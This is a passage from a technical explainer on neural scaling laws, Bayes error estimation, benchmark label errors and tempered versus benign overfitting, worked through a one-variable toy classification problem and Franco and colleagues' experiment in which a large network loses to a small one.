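Here y is the error or another score, x is the quantity being scaled, and a is the floor. The slope is c₀ when x is far below d, where the bracket is close to 1, and c₀ + c₁ when x is far above d. The constant f sets how gradually the slope changes. For the plain network on CIFAR-100, c₀ would be about 0.23 and c₁ about −0.13. If c₀ is zero, the curve starts flat, as it does while a network is still guessing. If c₀ + c₁ is negative, the curve turns upward, which the simpler formulas can't express. Each further break adds another bracket to the formula.

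With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit proves little. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested its forecasts on points left out of the fit. The formula gave the best forecasts on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, compared with about 4% and 5% for a power law with a floor.

Even this formula can't predict a sharp break. When a transformer learned to add four-digit numbers, its error began to fall steeply at about 415 training examples. Caballero and colleagues could extrapolate the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. In a simulation without random variation, they still needed points up to 415. A flat start to a curve therefore doesn't show whether the error will later drop sharply.

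*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits language-model loss with a similar formula, a floor plus two power laws in compute. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods produce a single best curve and don't measure how uncertain the forecast is.

### Beating a power law by choosing the examples

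Scaling curves also depend on how the training examples were chosen. In the noise-free task of separating A from B with a cut on a line, only the highest B and the lowest A affect the answer, so a learner with 1,000 examples could throw away the other 998 and make the same cut.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into a theory of data pruning. The paper analyses a linear classifier trained on labels from another linear classifier. With randomly chosen examples, the error falls as 1/n. If the classifier is trained on only a fixed fraction of the examples, those nearest the boundary, the error falls exponentially at first and then as 1/n again. Sustaining the exponential rate requires keeping a smaller and smaller fraction of a larger and larger pool. When data is scarce, it is better to keep the easy examples, because the classifier first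 has to learn roughly where the boundary is.

Sorscher and colleagues saw faster-than-power-law curves in image classifiers trained on house numbers, CIFAR-10 (a ten-class counterpart to CIFAR-100) and ImageNet. A network pretrained on a larger image collection performed as well after further training on a well-chosen tenth of CIFAR-10 as it did after training on the full set. On ImageNet, they could drop only about 20% of the examples without losing performance, and most of the ten methods they tried for ranking examples did poorly.

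The improvement applies to the number of examples kept, not the number collected, and it requires ranking the examples well. In the theory, if the classifier that ranks them is 10 degrees off the true direction, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain.

Noisy labels cause a more basic difficulty. On the x problem, even a network that predicts the true probabilities has its largest errors on Bs with x above 0.5 and As with x below 0.5. A new network trained on only those examples would learn the reverse of the right answer.

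### What a flat curve can mean

A curve may flatten because the error is already as low as the task allows, because the training data has run out, or because the network's design prevents further improvement. The experimenter can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time.

| What limits the error | More data | More parameters, same design | Another design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness in the labels | No gain | No gain | No gain |
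| Too little data | Error falls | Little or no gain | Perhaps some gain |
| The design | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Error falls |

MobileNetV2's error on CIFAR-100 levelled off at about 30%. A lower error was possible, because the plain network reached 24.7% with the same training images, so MobileNetV2's design must be at least part of the reason. Alnemari and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set, so more images might also have helped MobileNetV2.

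Čadež and Kim varied both the amount of data and the size of the network. With only 224 or 448 images, increasing the network's size stopped reducing the error on one of the physical constants and in some cases raised it slightly. With more images, the same increase in size kept lowering the error, so the shortage of data had caused the plateau. Some curves also became irregular as the squared error neared 2 × 10⁻⁷, the limit of the computer's 32-bit arithmetic.

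A floor estimated from a fitted curve is weak evidence that the labels are random. In *Scaling Laws for the Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-trained Image Classifiers*, Prato, Guiroy and colleagues (2021) pretrained several model designs on growing shares of ImageNet and tested them on new classes, with one labelled example per class. The fitted floors ranged from about 28% to 40% error, depending on the design and how it used the examples. The test tasks were the same for every design, so the higher floors can't be limits of the task. Each fit also used only five dataset sizes.

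Two checks can prevent a misreading of the scaling curve. The first is to compare the score with that of always giving the most common answer, because a network near that level may not have started to learn. The second is to consider the size of the test set. MRPC has only 408 test examples, so a score's sampling error is about two percentage points, which is enough to hide a real improvement.

Plotting loss alongside error also helps, because error can stay flat while a network grows more overconfident. Accuracy hardly changed between the two largest MobileNetV2 networks, but calibration error rose from 0.059 to 0.072.

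## What is the best accuracy any classifier can reach?

When classes overlap, even a classifier built from the true data distribution makes mistakes. The most accurate classifier predicts the most probable class for each input. It is called the Bayes classifier, and its error rate is the Bayes error.

The proof that nothing beats it is short. Let p_k(x) be the probability that an input at x belongs to class k, and let max p(x) be the largest of these probabilities. A classifier that answers k at x is right with probability p_k(x), which is at most max p(x). A classifier that picks its answer at random is right with a weighted average of the p_k(x), and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), which applies this bound to diagnosing pupils' mistakes in algebra, adds the condition that the random choice must not depend on the true label. Every classifier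 is therefore wrong at x with probability at least 1 − max p(x), and averaging over all inputs gives

Bayes error = E[1 − max p(x)]

The argument does not depend on how the classifier works, so the limit is the same for a rule of thumb and a network with a trillion parameters.

### The two floors of the x problem

In the x problem, the classes are equally common, with density 2x for A and 2(1 − x) for B. (The factor of 2 makes each density integrate to 1.) The inputs as a whole have density ½ · 2x + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1, so every x between 0 and 1 is equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A at x is (½ · 2x)/1, or x itself. The Bayes classifier answers A above 0.5 and B below it, and its accuracy is

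∫₀¹ max(x, 1 − x) dx = 2 ∫ from ½ to 1 of x dx = 1 − ¼ = 75%

The lowest possible cross-entropy belongs to a network that gives A a probability of exactly x:

−∫₀¹ [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)] dx = −2 ∫₀¹ x ln x dx = −2 × (−¼) = 0.5 nats

A score above 75% on a finite test set doesn't contradict the proof. With 100 test examples, the Bayes classifier's score has a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, so 80% wouldn't be unusual. The standard deviation falls to 0.4 points with 10,000 examples.

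The irreducible term in a scaling law estimates one of these floors, the 0.5 nats if the law is for cross-entropy or the 25% if it is for error rate. One floor does not determine the other. If every input had a 75% chance of being an A, the Bayes error would also be 25%, but the lowest cross-entropy would be 0.56 nats. If the labels were certain for half the inputs and coin tosses for the other half, the Bayes error would again be 25%, but the lowest cross-entropy would be 0.35 nats.

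The floors also depend on how common each class is. If A makes up a share π of cases, the Bayes error of the x problem is π(1 − π). At π = 0.9 that is 9%, barely better than the 10% error from always answering A. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) therefore studies the best achievable value of other measures, including the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates within each class. On the x problem, the lowest achievable balanced error rate is 25% whatever the value of π.

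### Franco and colleagues' classificability limit

Franco and colleagues propose an upper bound on accuracy that they call the classificability limit, and describe it as a measure based on entropy. It is one minus the average of a term

H(x) = −Σ p_k log(p_k/ρ_k)

where ρ_k is a normalising quantity. To choose ρ_k, they consider a region in which the class probabilities are constant. The best strategy there is to bet on the most common class, so they want the term to equal 1 − max p. They get this by setting ρ_k = p_k · e^(1 − max p). The ratio p_k/ρ_k is then e^(−(1 − max p)) for every class, and its logarithm is −(1 − max p). Since the p_k add up to 1, H(x) = 1 − max p(x).

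The exponential cancels the logarithm, so the term is not an entropy in the usual sense. At x = 0.8, the Shannon entropy is 0.72 bits, while Franco and colleagues' term is 0.2, the error rate of the Bayes classifier at that point. The limit is therefore the expected value of max p(x), which is the Bayes accuracy for equally weighted classes. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) gives one minus this expression as the standard definition of the Bayes error.

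A sign error in the paper obscures this. Equation 4, which introduces the normalisation, omits the minus sign before the sum. With the paper's ρ_k, it would give a best accuracy of 125% on the x problem. Equation 8, which defines the estimator, includes the minus sign and is correct.

Nobody knows p(x) for a real task, so Franco and colleagues estimate it from neighbouring examples. For each example, they take either all the others within some radius or a fixed number of the closest ones, and find the share that belongs to the most common class. If 8 of an example's 10 neighbours are labelled A, its share is 0.8. The average of these shares is the estimated limit on accuracy.

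The estimate fails when the radius is too small or too large. As the radius shrinks to zero, each example is left alone in its neighbourhood, so no labels disagree and the estimate goes to 100%. Once the radius is large enough for every neighbourhood to contain the whole dataset, the estimate is just the share of the most common class, which is 50% on the x problem.

Small neighbourhoods also give estimates that are too high because the largest share in a small sample tends to exceed the largest true probability. On the x problem the size of this bias has an exact answer. Suppose the data is so dense that all the neighbours have practically the same x. The number of As among k neighbours is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to k, which gives these averages:

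| Neighbours | Estimated limit (true value 75%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 6 | 78.6% |
| 16 | 76.5% |
| 32 | 75.8% |

Franco and colleagues used between 6 and 32 neighbours on real datasets, so this bias could reach a few points. When data are sparse, neighbours from across a class boundary bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

An older method uses nearest neighbours to estimate a range for the Bayes error. The classifier copies the label of the nearest training example. With enough data, that example has almost the same x, so its label is a second independent draw and differs from the true one with probability 2x(1 − x), or one third on average. As *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) recounts, Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited data, this error is at most twice the Bayes error. An observed error of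 33.3% would therefore put the Bayes error of the x problem between 16.7% and 33.3%, which is a reliable but wide range.

### When models beat the estimated limit

Franco and colleagues first tested their estimate on points in the plane arranged as concentric circles, two moons or four blobs, with adjustable noise. As the noise rose, the estimate followed the accuracy of four kinds of model fairly closely. They then generated harder datasets with 32 to 512 features and 4 to 64 classes. The estimate matched the accuracy of neural networks well for 4 and 8 classes but got worse with more classes. Stronger and weaker models reached about the same accuracy as the networks, which suggests that the error was in the estimate. With 64 classes, its 32 neighbours are too few to measure the probability of each class.

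On public datasets from healthcare, ecology, economics and other fields, the estimate was usually close to the average accuracy of the best model, but in several cases models exceeded it. No model can exceed the true limit except by luck on a finite test set, so Franco and colleagues looked for faults in their estimates.

The Car Evaluation dataset, which describes cars by six categorical attributes, shows one such fault. A simple deterministic rule assigns the label, so the Bayes error is zero. But each combination of attributes has too few examples, so the estimator has to include neighbouring combinations, some of which have different labels, and it counts the differences as randomness. On Digits, a set of small images of handwritten numbers, the fault is in the measure of distance, because a 1 and a 7, or a 3 and an 8, can have similar pixels even though a reader easily tells them apart.

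Franco and colleagues tried six measures of distance and argue that the one giving the highest estimated limit on accuracy is closest to the natural geometry of the data. Choosing the highest is reasonable when the main error comes from mixing unlike neighbours. But if small neighbourhoods have already inflated the estimates, it inflates the result further.

They also repeated the estimate on random 80% subsamples of four larger datasets. In three of the four, the new estimate was closer to the accuracy at which the training and test accuracy of random forests met as the data grew. They had found that this meeting point often matched the known limit on synthetic data. It is weaker evidence on real data, because training and test accuracy also meet when a model is too simple for the task, but at a level below the Bayes accuracy.

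### Estimates from people's votes

If many people label the same input, the share who choose each class estimates that class's probability without using neighbouring inputs. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) applies this to tasks with two classes. If 40 of 50 people call a picture an animal, its soft label is 0.8 and the smaller share is 0.2. The estimated Bayes error is the average of the smaller shares over all the pictures, so the calculation needs only the labels. If the soft labels are the true probabilities, an estimate from 10,000 pictures is within 0.7 percentage points of the true Bayes error with 95% confidence.

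Using a trained network's own probabilities as soft labels can underestimate the Bayes error. Ishida and colleagues found this in three of four synthetic tests, because the network was overconfident. If a network gives A a probability of 0.99 at x = 0.8, the estimated error floor there is 1% instead of the true 20%.

About 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Ishida and colleagues grouped its ten classes into two in four different ways, for example animals against artefacts. In all four, a Vision Transformer had a lower test error than the Bayes error estimated from these labels. They suspected that the network had overfitted the test set. Its error was higher on a newly collected test set, but still below the estimate.

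They attribute this to differences in how the two sets of labels were produced. The original labels came from the search terms used to find full-sized photographs, and labellers later checked them. The 50 volunteers saw only versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so they were less certain. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from the volunteers' votes, its error was equal to or slightly above the estimated minimum. The estimate was therefore plausible as the lowest possible error for predicting a volunteer's vote, but too high for predicting the original label.

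Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, separated two sources of error in such estimates. The first is the finite number of votes, which can only make the estimate too low and has little effect for inputs whose class probabilities are far from fifty-fifty. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, they proved that this error is at most 0.28 percentage points, while the earlier bound was 55.7. The second is shrinking the images, which makes the estimate too high, by a much larger amount.

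To correct it, they rescale the soft labels to match the original labels while keeping their order. If the order is right, the estimate converges to the true Bayes error as the amount of data grows. Matching only the overall class frequencies is not enough, because with two equally common and perfectly separable classes, giving every input a soft label of 0.5 matches the frequencies but implies a Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero.

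The choice of method still matters a great deal. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) applied several estimators to a dataset of texts labelled with emotions. The same classifier's measured closeness to the ceiling ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator.

### An exact answer for an approximate distribution

In *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) compute the Bayes error without using human votes. They train a normalizing flow, a generative model that turns random points into images by a reversible transformation. The points are drawn from simple bell-shaped distributions, one per class. Because a reversible transformation loses no information, the Bayes error they compute for these distributions is also exact for the generated images.

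Whether the estimate holds for real images depends on how well the flow has learned them. On six of the eleven datasets Theisen and colleagues studied, the best published model already had a lower error than the estimated minimum. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but on CIFAR-10 the estimate was 2.46% and the best model's error was 0.3%. Theisen and colleagues point out that their flow fitted CIFAR-10 poorly, probably because it had too few training images.

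The generated images are more useful for testing classifiers, because their exact Bayes error is known. Theisen and colleagues varied how much the classes overlapped, trained a standard network on 60,000 generated images, and compared its error with the Bayes error. The two were close when the classes overlapped little, but the gap grew as the overlap increased. A network can therefore be further from the lowest possible error on a noisy task than on a clean one.

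### Wrong labels in the benchmarks

Some of the remaining error on standard benchmarks comes from mistakes in the test labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used trained models to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets. Five paid workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked only a random sample. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. These counts leave out any mistakes the models did not flag, and they include unclear cases. Of the 54 errors counted in CIFAR-10, only 18 had another class that most workers preferred.

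Later work found more label errors in ImageNet. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show objects from several classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) had put the share of wrong labels at about 20%. Even careful relabelling involves judgement. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that two independent relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

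| Test set | Wrong or disputed labels | Floor from a generative model | Lowest model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.15% | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5–0.8% | 2.46% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | 6–20% | none | 8.7% |

The model errors for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are the lowest that Theisen and colleagues listed in 2021. The ImageNet figure is for EVA-02, the most accurate of ten models Volkov and colleagues tested in 2026. They measured its error against the original labels, on images that contain at least one ImageNet class. Models have almost no room to improve on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 model makes about 30 mistakes on the test set, so it must agree with the original label on at least 24 of the 54 images that Northcutt and colleagues count as label errors.

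When accuracy is measured against the original labels, a classifier's error rate can be lower than the share of wrong labels, because a model can learn mistakes that follow a pattern. A Bayes classifier for those labels would reproduce every predictable mistake. EVA-02 appears to reproduce some of them. Volkov and colleagues' figures imply that it gave the original, wrong label for at least 1,370 of 4,150 mislabelled images that contain an ImageNet class. It gave a correct label for about 1,400 of the 4,150.

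Correcting the labels therefore barely changed EVA-02's accuracy, from 91.33% to 91.38%, but raised that of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.54% to 77.64%. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image classifiers matched the original wrong labels more often, and the corrected labels less often, than smaller ones did. This did not change the ranking of models on the full test sets. But they calculated that a small network, ResNet-18, would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6 percentage points.

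ImageNet's remaining room for improvement is harder to judge. On images with a single object and a correct original label, EVA-02's error is 3.1%, so the Bayes error for such images is probably no higher than that. Guo tested 103 classifiers, 66 of them trained on ImageNet's own labels, and found 1,892 images that all 66 got wrong by the original labels. Of the images on which annotators reached a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 204 of the 1,892, or 0.4% of the dataset, were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. However, no single classifier classifies all the other images in the dataset correctly.

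### Changing the floor by changing the inputs

The Bayes error depends on which inputs the classifier receives. Replacing x with x² leaves it at 25%, because anyone can recover x from x². Replacing x with its distance from 0.5 raises it to 50%, because 0.2 and 0.8 become the same input, and As and Bs are then equally common at every distance. Shrinking photographs also discards information. Ishida and colleagues estimated a Bayes error of about 3.5% for telling tops, dresses and coats from other items in Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel grey pictures of clothing. They note that the original pictures, at 51 by 73 pixels, are much clearer, so their Bayes error is probably lower.

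A new measurement can lower the floor. Suppose each case in the x problem comes with a second number y, which has the same densities as x and is independent of x within each class. The probability of A is then xy/(xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)), and the best rule is to answer A when x + y is above 1. This rule gets an A wrong when x + y is below 1, which happens with probability

∫∫ 4xy dx dy over x + y < 1 = 1/6

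By symmetry, the same holds for Bs. The Bayes error falls from 25% to 16.7%, and the best accuracy rises to 83.3%. No network that receives only x can reach that accuracy, however many parameters or training examples it has. If y were only a copy of x, the Bayes error would stay at 25%.

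## Why did a large network lose to a small one on a one-variable task?

No classifier can average more than 75% accuracy on the x problem, and switching from B to A at x = 0.5 is enough to reach that limit. Franco and colleagues tested how close standard methods come to it as the number of examples grows, and the larger models did worse than the smaller ones. A flexible model may copy noisy labels from nearby training examples, which would lower its accuracy by 8.3 percentage points however much data it had. This explains the random forests' results well, but the neural networks' results only partly.

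### The experiment

Franco and colleagues compared two neural networks and two random forests. The large network has six hidden layers, with 1,024, 1,024, 512, 512, 256 and 128 units, and the small one has three, with 128, 64 and 32. With one input and two outputs, the large network has about 2 million parameters and the small one about 10,700. They trained both networks without regularisation, using Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter.

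A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote. On this task, each tree splits the range of x into intervals and gives one answer for each interval. The trees in one forest could grow without limit, and the trees in the other were constrained.

The paper plots accuracy against sample size, but its text gives no figures for these runs. The unconstrained forest and the large network both did worse than their smaller counterparts, even with a lot of data. The large network also got worse as the data grew, and Franco and colleagues describe it as learning the distribution properly from a relatively small sample and then failing to generalise from a larger one. They report that the simpler models came near the best solution with less data and stayed there.

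Both networks are far bigger than the task requires, since a single unit can represent one switch at x = 0.5. The large network is about 190 times the size of the small one.

### What copying labels costs

With plenty of data, the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is wrong at x with probability 2x(1 − x). At x = 0.8 it is therefore right 68% of the time, while always answering A there would be right 80% of the time. Averaged over all inputs,

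accuracy = 1 − ∫₀¹ 2x(1 − x) dx = 1 − 1/3 = 66.7%

More data brings the nearest example closer, but its label is just as noisy as before, so the accuracy stays at 66.7%.

Voting among several neighbours reduces the loss of accuracy. For an odd number k of neighbours, all at nearly the same x, the accuracy is (3k + 5)/(4(k + 2)).

| Neighbours that vote | Accuracy with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% |
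| 3 | 70.0% |
| 11 | 73.1% |
| 101 | 74.8% |

The unconstrained forest is almost exactly the case k = 1. If a tree grows until every interval contains only one class, it switches its answer halfway between neighbouring examples with different labels, as the nearest-neighbour rule does. Each tree normally trains on a random resample of the data, drawn with replacement and as large as the original. Any given example appears in about 63% of these resamples. The nearest example therefore decides the votes of about 63% of the trees, which is a majority, so it decides the forest's answer. With these usual settings, a large forest has an accuracy of 66.7% on the x problem, and adding more trees doesn't change that. Limiting the growth of the trees helps because each interval then pools the labels of many neighbours.

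A neural network can also copy labels if it has enough capacity. To fit every training label, it must change its answer between each pair of neighbouring examples with different labels. About a third of neighbouring pairs differ, so it needs about 330 changes for 1,000 examples and 33,000 for 100,000. The small network has only 224 hidden units. Units in its later layers can each add several bends to the output, but it should still reach its limit long before the large network does. This limit may have kept it from fitting the noise.

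### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Fitting every noisy label is not always this harmful. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by their test error as the number of training examples goes to infinity. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the Bayes error, catastrophic if it approaches that of random guessing, and tempered if it ends up in between. On the x problem, the Bayes error is 25% and random guessing gives 50%. The nearest-neighbour rule approaches 33.3%, so its overfitting is tempered. The same is true of a vote among any fixed number of neighbours. If the number of neighbours grows slowly with the dataset, the error approaches 25%.

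Mallinar and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks are usually tempered when they fit all their training labels. They trained a large image network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after randomly flipping a share of the training labels. Flipping more labels led to more errors on correctly labelled test images, and these errors did not disappear as the training set grew. Across their classification experiments, the test error approached the share of flipped labels, as it does with the nearest-neighbour rule, so flipping 10% of the labels led to an error of about 10%.

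An even simpler task had the same outcome. The inputs were points on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the correct label was the same for all of them, but some training labels were flipped. A three-layer network trained until it fitted every training label never fully learned to give the one correct answer, even when few labels were flipped and the sample was large.

### Why one dimension is a bad case

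*From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) proves that this happens in one dimension. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the x problem. The correct label is always +1, but each training label is flipped to −1 with probability p. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and fits all the labels. With very small steps and long enough training, its parameters approach a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for fitting every label with the smallest possible weights.

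For any such solution and a large enough sample, the share of inputs on which the network outputs −1 lies between c·p⁵ and C·√p, where c and C are constants. The lower bound comes from runs of five flipped labels, which start at a share p⁵ of the examples. A network of this kind can't stay positive in all four gaps within such a run, so it is wrong throughout at least one of them.

The upper bound comes from counting how often the labels change. Among m examples, the number of neighbouring pairs with different labels is roughly proportional to pm, so a network whose size is also proportional to pm can fit every example. Kornowski and colleagues show that the solutions favoured by training are hardly more complex than this, even if the network has many more units. A standard generalisation bound then limits the error to about √(pm/m) = √p.

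These bounds are far apart, at about 0.0003 and 0.45 for p = 0.2, ignoring the unknown constants. Under the stronger assumption that training reaches a local minimum of the weights, each bound is a constant times p. In that case, the network's output rises in a straight line from −1 at an isolated flipped example to +1 at the next correct one, crossing zero halfway, where the nearest-neighbour rule would also switch.

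None of these one-dimensional results depends on the network's width once it is wide enough to fit the labels, so they suggest that accuracy drops once, when the network becomes large enough to fit the noise, rather than continuing to fall as it grows. The theorems are also narrower than the experiment, since they concern only networks with one hidden layer and tasks where the correct answer is the same for every input. In the x problem, the better answer switches at 0.5, where the noise is greatest.

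In high dimensions, overfitting can be benign. Kornowski and colleagues prove this for low noise when the number of dimensions is roughly the square of the number of examples or more, provided that training gets close enough to the solution with the smallest weights. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost perpendicular to one another, so a network can fit one example with a flipped label and barely change its output elsewhere. The constant terms in its units then decide the answer for nearly all new inputs, and these favour the more common label. On a line, almost every new input lies between two close neighbours, and when their labels differ, the output has to change somewhere between them.

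In experiments, networks trained on 500 or 2,000 examples moved gradually from tempered to nearly benign overfitting as the number of dimensions increased, although with noise close to 50% the errors remained substantial even in the highest dimensions tested. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 units made almost no difference, which is further evidence that size itself is not the problem, at least among networks that already fit all the labels.

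*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) helps describe the difference by distinguishing between storing noise and expressing it. A model stores a noisy label if it can reproduce that label, and expresses the noise if its answers to new inputs depend on which noisy labels it saw. The nearest-neighbour rule expresses all the noise it stores. Another rule in the paper remembers every training label but uses it only when the exact same input recurs, and otherwise takes a majority vote among similar examples. It stores as much noise as the nearest-neighbour rule, but its error is 0.001 above the minimum, compared with about 0.12 for the nearest-neighbour rule.

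Benign overfitting is possible even on the one-variable task, because a function could have an extremely narrow spike at each noisy example and follow the right answer everywhere else. But ReLU networks of the kind Kornowski and colleagues study connect neighboring points with straight lines, so each noisy label affects a stretch of inputs about as wide as the gap between examples.

### Accuracy can hide a worse failure

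Whether overfitting counts as tempered also depends on how error is measured. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) studied one-variable regression, in which the network predicts a number. It analyzed the network with the smallest weights that passes through every noisy training point. As the sample grows, this network's absolute error settles at a multiple of the noise level with probability approaching 1, which is tempered overfitting, but its squared error grows without limit, which is catastrophic overfitting.

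The difference comes from the spacing of the points. If two neighbouring points are very close together but have different labels, the line through them is steep. The network sometimes extends this line across the next gap instead of bending at once, which produces a spike. The spike's height is proportional to the width of that gap divided by the larger of the two gaps on either side. If the gap is 100 times as wide as each of its neighbours, the spike can be on the order of 100 times the noise. Squaring the errors makes these rare spikes dominate the average. With evenly spaced inputs, the spikes stay small and overfitting is tempered under both measures.

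Joshi and colleagues point out that only the sign of the output affects the error rate in classification, so the height of a spike hardly matters. But it does matter for cross-entropy, the measure used in most scaling laws. If a network copies its nearest neighbour's label on the x problem and gives that label a probability of 0.99, its error rate is 33.3%, but its cross-entropy is 1.54 nats. That is more than three times the minimum of 0.5 and far worse than the 0.69 from always giving both labels a probability of 0.5. At a probability of 0.999, the cross-entropy rises to 2.3 nats with the same error rate. Franco and colleagues plotted only accuracy, so their large network may have been much further behind the small one in cross-entropy than in accuracy.

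More recent theory covers deeper networks. *Deep lifts* (2026) considers regression in which an adversary changes a fixed share of the training labels by a bounded amount. For deep networks that fit all the labels, it derives an upper bound on the error that is proportional to the share of changed labels and to the network's width, apart from logarithmic factors. Because this is only an upper bound, it doesn't show that wider networks do worse.

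### Why memorising is not the whole explanation

Franco and colleagues reported each neural network's accuracy at the epoch (one pass through the training data) where it did best on the test set. This should have hidden most of the damage from memorising noise. If the large network had learned the switch at 0.5 before it memorised the noise, its score would still have been near 75%.

A network that later memorises noise often goes through such a stage. Mallinar and colleagues trained a network to predict a constant from noisy examples. Its test error came close to the minimum early in training, then rose once the training error fell below the level of the noise. They also trained the same architecture on two kinds of handwritten digit, once for a single epoch and once until it fitted every label. After one epoch, the test error approached zero as the dataset grew, even with noisy labels.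 Only the network trained to fit every label was tempered.

*Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) proves that large size need not be an obstacle for ReLU networks with one hidden layer learning to separate two noisy classes. If training stops early, the network's error approaches the lowest possible, and its probabilities approach the true ones, as the data, width and training time grow together in the right way. This holds for any distribution with bounded inputs, including the x problem. The paper also proves that a one-variable classifier can't reach the lowest error on a noisy task if it fits every label and doesn't vary too wildly between training points. So memorising every label is harmful on the x problem, but a wide network can avoid this if training stops in time. The early-stopping proof uses plain gradient descent and trains only the first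 layer, so it does not directly cover a six-layer network trained with Adam.

Early stopping does not always help. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports an experiment whose training set contained 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 cars labelled at random. The larger and more complex networks did best after they had fitted all the random labels, and got only slightly worse with further training. But a network can easily tell cars from pets, so memorising the cars' labels need not affect how it classifies cats and dogs. On the x problem, the noisy examples lie among the others and look just like them.

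If full memorisation at the end of training can't explain the large network's result, something else must have gone wrong even at its best epoch. The network may have performed best between two measurements. With 100,000 examples and batches of 32, for instance, an epoch contains about 3,100 updates, and a large network can change a lot in that time. But every example in the first epoch is new, so the network can't have fitted the labels through repetition. Its fitted curve would have to bend sharply in response to each batch, which requires large update steps.

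The large network may have lost because its learning rate was too high. The paper does not state the learning rate for this experiment, or whether it was the same for both networks. A rate that suits a network with 10,700 parameters can be too high for a six-layer network with 2 million. The large network's answers might then keep fluctuating, or it might get stuck giving the same answer for every x, which is right only half the time. More data means more updates per epoch and so more chances for this to happen, which could explain why the network got worse as the sample grew. The training accuracy at the chosen epoch offers a way to check this conjecture, since it would be well above 75% if the network had memorised many labels but not if it had failed to train properly.

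Choosing the best epoch on the test set could also have created part of the decline. Suppose the large network's true accuracy was 66.7% at every epoch, and its scores at ten epochs varied independently. With 100 test examples, the best of the ten scores would average about 74%, close to the theoretical limit. With 10,000, it would average only 67.4%, so the network would seem to get worse with more data even though its true accuracy had not changed. The real effect would be smaller, because scores from successive epochs are not independent. It would also occur only if the test set grew with the training set, as it does when the researcher sets aside a fixed share of the samples. This could explain why the large network scored well with little data, but not why it still trailed the small one with a lot.

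Franco and colleagues don't give the number of training runs for the one-variable task, which matters because results can vary randomly between runs. In a later experiment on two-dimensional data, they trained 25 networks for each noise level to allow for this variation. They also used L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, with a network of the same shape as the small one here, but they did not report how the large network does on the x problem with such a penalty. And because the one-variable experiment compares only two sizes, which differ in both width and depth, it can't show whether accuracy falls gradually with size, drops at a certain point, or depends mainly on the number of layers.

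### What the result refutes

Franco and colleagues conclude that their experiment challenges the intuition that "bigger is always better". One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every case, and their random forest result is a secure one because it follows from simple arithmetic, does not depend on a learning rate, and holds for any amount of data. The network result is weaker evidence, since a poorly chosen learning rate or a few unlucky runs might have produced the gap. It still shows that a practitioner who enlarges a network without changing anything else can end up with a worse classifier.

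The result does not contradict the measured scaling laws, which come from tuned networks and large, varied datasets. The Baidu team kept only the best network size. On the x problem, this would have discarded the large network wherever the small one beat it, leaving a curve that levels off near 25% error.

A fairer comparison would include several sizes between 10,000 and 2 million parameters, with a learning rate tuned for each and many random starts. The experimenter would use a separate validation set to decide when to stop training, and measure accuracy on at least 10,000 new examples. Ji and colleagues' theorem suggests that a sufficiently wide network could then come close to 75%. The small network is reportedly near that limit already, so a larger one could at best match it.

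## When do more parameters or more data make a classifier worse?

Franco and colleagues' large network lost accuracy on the x problem as its training set grew. Such a loss can be temporary, as in double descent, where test error falls, rises to a peak, and falls again as a network grows, trains for longer or receives more data. It can also be permanent, as in dipping, where error rises as the data grows and never comes back down. The two have different remedies, but an experimenter who sees only the rising part of a curve can't tell which it is.

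### The peak at the interpolation threshold

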